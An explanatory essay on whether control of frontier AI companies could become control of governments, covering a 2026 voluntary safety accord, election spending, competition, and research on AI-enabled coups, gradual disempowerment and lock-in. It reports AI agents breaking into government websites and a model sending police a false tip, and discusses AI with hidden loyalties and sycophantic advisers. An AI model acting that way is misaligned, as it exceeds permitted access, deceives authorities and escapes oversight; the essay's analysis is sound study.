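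The accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check them. A committee of each company's board would read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this.

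Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them. The arrangement is weakest at companies where one owner has the most control, such as Meta and SpaceX, where the auditor would report to directors whom Zuckerberg and Musk can replace.

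The owners had access to the state, but that alone does not show they had captured it. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the lunch, and the next day gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. At the lunch, Musk sat on Trump's left and Huang on his right. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal.

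But several of these executives had just asked for a law, and President Trump turned them down. He praised the companies for the growth they would produce, and investment in data centres had already lifted the economy and the stock market. A president who depends on a boom will hesitate to interrupt it, even if nobody lobbies him. The owners' investment therefore gives them influence even when he refuses what they ask for.

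The administration did not give up its authority either. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The government was thus describing part of the voluntary system as compulsory less than a month after the system began.

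### What a government doesn't know

Officials can only stop what they know about. Görgen reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI did not notice, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. The Commerce Department was apparently unaware that the agents had been in its own website at around the time it was forcing Anthropic's models off the market.

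Most governments have less power over frontier AI companies than Washington does. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia can fine a company or block its products, but it can't order changes inside a laboratory in San Francisco. Chesterman argues that frontier AI depends on a few firms in a few countries, and that only those countries' governments can easily reach them. In a 2024 United Nations agreement, member states committed to following international law on digital technology, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect it.

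Even the American government's controls on AI can disappear after an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting the export of some advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips.

In the United States, state governments can also act on AI companies, as well as the president. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. If these proposals became law, they would fill two of the largest gaps in the September accord.

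Congress may also act after the Democrats take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected a bill requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models to pass within months. The Democrats could have 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, according to Hashim's figures from the morning after the election. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Trump could therefore probably block a bill that most of Congress wanted, though Hashim thinks the Republican defeat made Trump more likely to sign one.

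### Half a billion dollars

Owners can also try to choose who governs. Musk spent more on the November 2026 elections than any donor had spent in a single American election cycle. Bloomberg put the total at $486 million (Political Wire, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*, 2026), and CNBC put it at $515 million (Porter, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, 2026). More than $200 million of this went into the Texas Senate race, according to Mesa (*Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, 2026), but the Democrat, James Talarico, won.

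Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost. "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money", he said later that month. But he can afford to spend that much again, since the higher total is about a twentieth of the $10.5 billion in SpaceX shares that he promised American children in October.

Musk's money mostly supported Republicans in general rather than a position on AI. The super PACs that focused mainly on AI spent far less. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at about $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. These super PACs belonged to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz had funded, wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

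The networks' most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had beaten Bores without getting a friendlier candidate.

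In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In its one competitive race, it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly while the safety groups "won big".

That verdict counts the wins and losses fairly, but it exaggerates what voters decided about AI. The candidate the safety groups spent the most on lost too, and so did most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races. Democrats won almost everywhere, so groups that had backed them would have looked successful whatever their views on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most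 important issue. The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted directly on the industry. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures, although people can oppose a data centre near their home without having a view on who should own Anthropic.

### What money buys

Nobody can rerun the election without Musk's donations to see what difference they made. Musk said so himself, adding that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". Counting winners doesn't measure the effect of donations either, because donors can choose candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

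In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt examined elections to the House of Representatives in which the same two candidates had faced each other before. Because the candidates stayed the same while their spending changed, he could separate the effect of money from the candidates' appeal. He found that extra spending made very little difference to the vote.

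Political donations seem to help people get meetings with lawmakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the visitors were campaign donors and told others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their most senior staff were at least three times as likely to meet people identified as donors.

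Neither study includes anyone who spends half a billion dollars, and neither can detect bills that politicians were too afraid to introduce. White writes that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Alex Keena, a political scientist interviewed in Rogelberg's *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (2026), thinks donors have less influence on who wins than on which subjects a party talks about. The totals are also incomplete. In *$1.4 billion in dark money*, Legum (2026) traced that sum to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

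The two elections in which Musk spent heavily fit this research reasonably well. In 2024 he spent $290 million supporting Trump, who won and put him in charge of a task force to cut government spending. In 2026 he spent far more, his side lost, and the Democrats promised to investigate his businesses. The money may have changed few votes in either year, but after Trump won, it helped Musk get an unelected public position. Evidence about campaign donations can't settle the larger question of whether control of an AI company could bring control of the state.

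### Customers who can leave

Competition restrains an owner only if the people harmed by an abuse are customers who notice it and can switch to a rival. Someone who is overcharged for a chatbot can cancel, but if a model helps criminals shut down a power station, most of the victims won't be customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

Customers had plenty of alternatives in late 2026. On 28 October the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it compares (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). By 17 November, less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). Musk, the owner with the most control over his company, admitted in November that his next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude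 Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported.

With leads this short, an owner who made a model noticeably worse or more partisan would risk losing customers quickly. But three or four companies can act together more easily than thirty. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards. Görgen says they plan to launch it by early 2027. Agreed standards could ease the race that pushes each company to cut corners. They could also make it harder for a newcomer to compete, especially if the established companies write rules that only they can afford to follow.

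### Models that nobody can take back

Open-weight models are a more durable check. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't later raise the price, change the answers or cut off a user. The best ones come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies are adopting them because they are cheap and easy to customise, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX now owns.

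Open-weight models limit the power of governments as well as owners. The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 away from its users because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled, but no department can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Stratfor warned that restricting American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. If that happened, the controls would move customers without reducing the danger. Criminals can also use open-weight models without supervision, just as everyone else can.

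The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few owners. Users can keep the version they have, but they can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba publish the next one. Part of the Chinese companies' progress also comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one American official called this the main reason the gap with American models is narrowing, while people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. To the extent the official is right, competitors can copy only what the leaders release.

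### Chips, costs and hidden leads

A newcomer needs billions of dollars for training and a supply of advanced chips, which a few companies design and make. Chesterman lists computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment as the points where a few firms can block everyone else. American export controls limit how many of the best chips Chinese developers can buy, so the government that restrains the American owners also protects them from their most serious foreign competitors.

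Short leads could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the capability of the best models, by some sensible measure, doubles every four months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival then has a model about 1.7 times as capable. If capability starts doubling every month, the same lead makes the model eight times as capable. These numbers are invented, but this kind of acceleration is plausible. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in October that AI systems able to build their own successors would probably become possible in 2027.

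Public rankings may also miss the most important leads. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Withholding a dangerous model from the public may be the responsible choice. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

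Customers also can't put pressure on a developer by cancelling subscriptions to a model it never sold, and competitors can't distil the model's answers. The developer can still use the model for research and pull further ahead. But until such a model can earn money in some other way, the company has to sell something to pay for its chips, so it still needs customers and investors.

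## Could control of an AI company become control of a country?

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the courts and collect taxes, and workers to produce something to tax. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, which has spread power more widely than most rulers wanted. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives the example of Ghana, where a military government grew so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one.

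AI that could fight, govern and work would free a ruler from this dependence. The third step in the critics' argument, that whoever controls the models has power over society, would then be true in its most extreme form. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the possibility of an AI-enabled coup in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In such a coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters.

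### Why plotters need people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies rarely have them. A few battalions can be enough for a coup if everyone else stands aside. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever seems certain to win. In the United States, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so they probably wouldn't follow a general who ordered them to march on Congress.

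An elected leader can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters until neither opposes the leader. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before this happened there. Such a leader still needs thousands of willing helpers and has to offer them some justification.

### Three risk factors

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

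- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader. Human soldiers and officials may refuse an illegal order, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey.
- AI systems could have hidden loyalties. They would appear to serve the public or their users while really serving one person.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI, and with it better strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking than anyone who might oppose them.

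Each of these makes the others more likely. A chief executive whose staff were all obedient AI systems would have no human employees to object to a hidden loyalty or report it. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could outclass the people checking for hidden loyalties, and could ask it how to persuade an army to adopt systems that obey one leader. Multiplying the chances as if they were independent would therefore understate the danger, as it would with the five steps of the critics' argument.

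In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three risk factors needed AI "much more advanced" than anything that existed. They meant systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties matter much more once governments and armies depend on AI. By late 2026, AI was very good at hacking and wrote most of the code at the leading developers, but no army had replaced its soldiers with robots.

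### Counting the AI workers

By 2030, according to Forethought, a single AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. The project can carry out about 10²³ calculations a second. Forethought's other figures imply this number.
2. A human brain does the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
3. AI becomes as efficient as the brain, so that it needs no more calculations to do the same work. Dividing 10²³ by the two figures for the brain gives between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each thinking at human speed.
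4. Each copy works all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800. That is nearly five times as long, so the copies do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people.

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. If the high estimate is right, it is easy to believe Forethought's claim that one project could put far more labour into weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. If the low estimate is right, the project would have to concentrate its AI workers in those fields, or the AI would have to be much more skilled than people. Forethought expects the AI to be that skilled, and that this could multiply its output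 by a further factor of ten or more.

Physical work also needs robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1.

The developers are still far from the low estimate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its research organisation uses 5.7 days of AI agents' work per human researcher per day. Even if all of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees were researchers, its agents would do about 26,000 days of work each day. If an agent's day of work is equivalent to a person's, OpenAI would need nearly 200 times as much to reach the low estimate.

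### A chief executive and a president

Forethought lists heads of state and military officials, as well as company leaders, among those who might stage an AI-enabled coup, so not all of these scenarios depend on private ownership.

A chief executive starts with a large advantage over a president because the company already has the best models. A president would have to take control of them or persuade the company to hand them over. A chief executive can also insist that the company's AI systems obey management, and few outsiders would notice, whereas a president who tried this across the government would face resignations and lawsuits. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of drones.

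On the AXRP podcast, Davidson pointed out that a president, who already commands an army, could argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as soldiers and drones do now. A chief executive could not make that argument and would have to rely on loyalties hidden in the AI, which might be discovered years later. The armed forces would also check the systems they bought, and would probably use hundreds of different ones in different machines. Davidson was unsure whether any company's model could secretly control them all, and saw this as a reason for hope.

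In an interview, Daniel Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers don't stage coups with their own weapons. Davidson knew of none that had, and explained that they have competitors and that their weapons need soldiers. AI could remove both obstacles if machines did the fighting and one company's AI designed them all. The closest precedents are the American fruit companies that operated in much poorer countries. One of them arranged a military coup, but it still needed soldiers.

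The Forethought scenario that combines all three risk factors is set inside a government. An official named Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project, replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. Reeves owns no part of the project, but he succeeds because he controls it and nobody can check what he is doing.

The danger comes from control much more than from ownership or wealth. Private ownership still matters because it gives a company the best models from the start and can make its leader very hard to remove if colleagues become suspicious. Musk has this protection at SpaceX, but Altman doesn't have it at OpenAI. A billionaire who controlled no AI company would have neither advantage.

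Davidson suggested a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might depend on two steps, each about 40% likely, which would give 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or a president might try. The 10% covers both, so his estimate for a coup by a company leader alone must be lower.

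### Would the AI stay loyal?

Filan argued that the plotter faces another difficulty, because anyone who gave an AI system a hidden loyalty would have to wonder whether it had a different one, hidden from them too. A chief executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of handing control of the world to an AI.

Davidson was not convinced, because a company that trusted its model enough to sell it everywhere would probably trust it in a coup too. But he conceded that leaders who worry about losing control of AI would hesitate to put it in charge of an army. By that reasoning, Dario Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, should be harder to tempt than a chief executive who dismisses it. That is some comfort, but it depends on the beliefs of whoever is in charge.

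### How long can a company keep the best AI to itself?

Exclusive access to the most capable AI helps someone plotting a coup only until competitors catch up. If that takes only weeks, the coup's opponents will soon have AI that is just as good.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. But about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public, so anyone with early access had very little time to use that advantage to overthrow a government.

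However, release dates show only when a company chose to share a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes the AI agents working inside the developers as the real frontier, and outsiders don't know how far ahead of the public models they are. Companies also have good reasons to hold models back. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can give an internal system access to private data and use it for research too valuable or risky to share. Altman has set a goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The first company to build one would have a strong reason not to sell it to competitors.

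But many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic use or test the unreleased models, so a company's exclusive access does not give one person sole access. A chief executive planning a coup would have to shut most of those employees out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors with special access could themselves misuse or alter internal models without the safeguards that protect the public.

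Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and that the risk would be serious even with several equally capable companies. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker. Davidson himself said on AXRP that just two separate companies would provide many of the benefits of competition, because each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties. The main danger is that one company gets so far ahead that no one else can check it.

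### Would anyone notice?

Forethought accepts that secret private armies have been practically impossible, because building an army takes years, factories and thousands of workers, any of whom might talk. But it argues that AI could design weapons much faster, and that robots could build them without human witnesses. Once a state had automated its own forces, a plotter might be able to take control of those instead of building an army.

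Both answers depend on far more machines than exist today, so for now this objection is strong against a coup by a company. It would weaken as armies replaced soldiers with machines. It is already fairly weak against a coup by a president, because a president who acts openly doesn't care whether people notice, only whether they can do anything about it.

Relying on the company itself to notice isn't safe either. OpenAI missed its own agents' intrusions into government websites, which is a reason to have outsiders look too.

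### Living off AI

Power could also shift slowly and legally. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes earns more when its citizens are educated, healthy and free to start businesses, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and courts. That reason is weaker when the money comes from oil, because the government then earns much the same whatever happens to most of its people. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than others, a pattern that economists call the resource curse.

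Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. If machines do nearly all the work, companies won't need employees, and governments will tax AI companies instead of wages. Neither would have a financial reason to invest in ordinary people. If one AI company paid a third of a government's revenue, its owner could influence policy by threatening to move it abroad, without breaking any law.

In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with countries that rely on natural resources. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75%, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. They suggest the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like these.

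But this seems a poor warning sign, judging by their own figures. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, yet Norway has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person in the two decades to 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

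Drago and Laine note that one of these exceptions, Norway, was a stable democracy with honest, capable officials before it found oil. They cite research showing that countries with strong democracies mostly avoided the harm, but they doubt that many other countries could copy Norway. According to an account they quote, Oman's rulers spent money on the public because they feared a revolt. AI might remove that fear by letting a government detect and crush any uprising.

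The answer about Oman is more convincing than the one about Norway. The question matters most in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are. That country was a democracy long before it had AI, so Norway's success is encouraging. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, officials and oil workers. We don't yet know what happens when a government needs neither its people's taxes nor their work, because no country has been in that position.

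### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the argument further, without assuming that anyone is seeking power. They point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy and that workers have long received about 60% of its income. They argue that the economy and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither could function without people.

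Each step in replacing people with AI could be sensible. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A country that keeps human soldiers worries about a neighbour with faster machines. Officials come to rely on AI to draft laws, then to interpret them. People might stay rich throughout but lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford the basics.

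*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a similar process within the developers, which are delegating more of their research to AI agents. The endpoint is a company in which no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. Anthropic's founders could then still hold their majority of the votes but approve whatever their AI recommended.

Gradual disempowerment therefore complicates the case against rich owners, because the pressure comes from competition, which would also act on a company owned by the public. The owners could eventually lose control along with everyone else, though ownership would still determine who received the profits in the meantime.

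One objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. As AI takes people's jobs and influence, they can organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use it. The local votes against data centres in 2026 support this. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and expect AI to make protests easier to prevent. That could happen later, but people in 2026 still had their votes and most of their jobs, which is a good reason to act early. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI arrives.

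### Safeguards

Forethought's proposed safeguards against coups would apply to both presidents and chief executives. Developers would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power or build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Independent auditors would examine the models and their training. Security rules would bind even the most senior executives, so that nobody could alter a model alone. Governments would buy military AI from several unrelated developers and ensure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. They would also give people an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

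Some of these safeguards are already written down, such as the rule in Anthropic's constitution against helping anyone seize power, but a company can rewrite its own rules. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. They answer that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, that a supplier can't change a government contract by itself, and that many people would seize power if the chance arose but wouldn't work to create one.

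Requiring AI systems to obey the law is also an incomplete safeguard. Filan observed on AXRP that the United States exists because its founders broke British law, and that laws are often unclear in a crisis. Soldiers in a constitutional crisis have to decide whom to obey. An automated army would need instructions in advance about whom to obey, and whoever wrote them would have great power over the outcome. Davidson agreed that this was a problem and suggested that AI systems might predict how judges acting in good faith would rule.

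Sharing powerful AI widely would prevent exclusive access, but it would also give criminals better tools. As a compromise, Forethought proposes publishing most capabilities and sharing the dangerous ones with several independent groups, including auditors, safety institutes and legislators from every major party. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos to selected organisations first, though it chose them itself. Forethought also advises against merging the leading developers into one national project unless other dangers require it, because no equally capable competitor would remain to check the project's models.

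## Would rule by a few people lead to bad outcomes?

Suppose every safeguard fails and a few people gain decisive power that nobody can check. The fourth step of the critics' argument is that they would use it badly or without answering to anyone. They would be unaccountable by definition, since nobody could check them. It is less obvious that everyone else would be poorer or less safe, because that depends on who the rulers are and what happens when they make mistakes.

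### Who gets the job

Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played a part in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They argue that such people often rise to power and that advanced technology would let them do far more damage.

Even if ruthless people are rare, they could be common among those who seize power. Suppose 1% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power when the chance comes. About 17% of those who seize it will then be ruthless. If ruthless people are 100 times as likely to seize power, about half will be.

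Selection for psychopathic traits seems much weaker in ordinary business. Landay, Harms and Credé pooled earlier research in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders. Few of the people studied were competing for anything like control of the most powerful AI, but the route to power probably still matters. Someone whose company happens to pull far ahead may only have been good at running it, whereas someone who plots a coup is willing to break the law to rule.

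### Does wealth or power make people worse?

The best-known evidence that rich people behave badly is *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), by Piff and colleagues. In one study, researchers watched a pedestrian crossing in California and found that drivers of expensive cars were less likely to stop for someone waiting to cross. Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated this study and the paper's other traffic study, and found no such pattern. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately delivered letters to the wrong homes in the Netherlands, and rich households were considerably more likely than poor ones to pass them on. The case that wealth itself makes people selfish is therefore weak.

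The evidence about power is somewhat better. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues had people play games for money in which a leader decided how much everyone received. Leaders could take extra for themselves, but this reduced the total for the group. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more when the researchers gave them more followers or more options. But the sums were small, and a short game can't show how decades in charge of a country would change someone.

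### What happened under autocrats

A ruler's effect on a country is hard to measure because countries often change leaders when the economy is doing badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The economy didn't determine when they died, so if growth changed unusually over the next five years, the change of leader was the likely cause.

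The researchers found that growth changed in autocracies, but they detected no effect in democracies. They estimated that an autocrat who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make a country roughly 50% richer after 20 years. The effect was particularly strong where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death.

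However, growth fell after some deaths and rose after others, and the average change across all 57 was close to zero. So unchecked rulers make a large difference, but this study alone doesn't show that the difference is usually bad.

Studies of how much economic growth varies between countries fit this. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that the fastest-growing and slowest-growing countries were both more likely to be autocracies. According to a blog post, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance of growth in that paper's data was 4.5 times higher among dictatorships, so a typical dictatorship was about twice as far from the average as a typical democracy. *The autocratic gamble* (Temple and Monteforte, 2020) also found that long-term growth varied more among autocracies.

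In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) found stronger evidence that autocrats harm economic growth than that they help it. They used data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, and credited each autocrat with all the growth during his or her rule. By chance alone, about 2.5% of autocrats would seem to have raised growth significantly, and another 2.5% to have lowered it. In fact, 3.3% seemed to have raised it, which chance could easily explain, while 6.8% seemed to have lowered it, which is more than chance could explain. Countries with seemingly successful autocrats had also been growing about as fast before those autocrats took over.

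Economists still disagree about whether democracies or autocracies develop faster on average. Knutsen (2026), in *Business case for democracy*, notes that a few recent studies find faster development under autocracy, while others favour democracy. There is more agreement about economic disasters. *Democracy versus dictatorship?* found that autocracies run by a party did better than democracies during growth spurts, but that democracies were likely to prevent large collapses. A country that avoids collapse can try again, which is a good reason to prefer democracy even if both systems develop equally fast on average.

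Choosing a good autocrat would also be difficult. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found a statistically significant effect for only a few. If economists usually can't tell which leaders were good for growth even with decades of data, people are unlikely to be able to tell in advance.

### Is a founder like a dictator?

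A founder who holds most of the votes resembles a dictator in one important way, because the people underneath can't vote the founder out. The effect on results also seems similar. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), found that companies had more variable returns when the chief executive held more of the decision-making power.

A founder today can do much less harm than a dictator, because employees can resign, customers can go elsewhere, and courts can rule against the founder. Many people living under a dictator can't leave or successfully challenge him in court. Mao's rule is therefore weak evidence of how Zuckerberg would run Meta next year.

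Rizio and Skali describe a theory by De Luca, Litina and Sekeris in which a dictator who owns a large part of the economy has a selfish reason to make it grow. A founder with decisive power over society would have the same reason. But if AI replaced most human work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the founder owned the AI, growth would help ordinary people much less.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

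A ruler can cause a disaster without being cruel. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao forced farmers into communes and demanded enormous harvests. Local officials were afraid to report failure, so they reported record crops, and the state took grain that people needed to eat. Tens of millions died. In a country with a free press and opposition parties, someone would probably have exposed the false figures much sooner.

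AI advisers could give a ruler better information than frightened officials do. But a ruler can also choose advisers that flatter, and companies already struggle to stop their models from telling users what they want to hear.

China eventually changed course, partly because Mao died. A ruler with advanced AI might be able to prevent that kind of correction. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how someone could fix a set of values in place for a very long time:

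1. The ruler builds AI systems that share those values, or stores a detailed record of them for the systems to consult.
2. The systems keep many copies in different places and compare them, so that they can repair any copy that changes.
3. They run the government and the armed forces, and since they don't age, there is never a successor with different ideas.
4. They stop anyone else from building a rival power.

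Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if nothing from outside disrupted it. MacAskill (2025) similarly argues in *Better Futures* that people alive this century will be able to predictably influence the far future. If that is right, the wide variation in results under autocrats is much more worrying than it was in the twentieth century, when a bad ruler lasted a few decades at most.

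Lock-in would require AI that faithfully pursues the same goals forever, and nobody knows how to build that. For example, Musk's company could not keep Grok's politics steady for a year. But a failed attempt might not be any safer, since the AI would still be in charge, with goals nobody had chosen.

### Could the rulers be generous?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines the more hopeful view that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a wonderful future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper held this view.

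One reason rule by a few people might turn out well is that people with almost unlimited wealth would run out of selfish things to buy, since a second palace is worth less to its owner than the first. Even a weak wish to help could then lead them to spend most of their money on others. Today's billionaires don't behave this way. Forethought estimates that they could earn about $800 billion a year after inflation from their $16 trillion of wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as a ruler's wish to own as many galaxies as possible or to build more and more shrines to himself.

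But even 6% could be enough to look after everyone. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, annual output would be roughly $1,100 trillion. If a few people owned all of that and divided 6% of it equally among eight billion people, each person would receive about $8,000 a year, more than most people live on now. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away far more than 6% of their stock.

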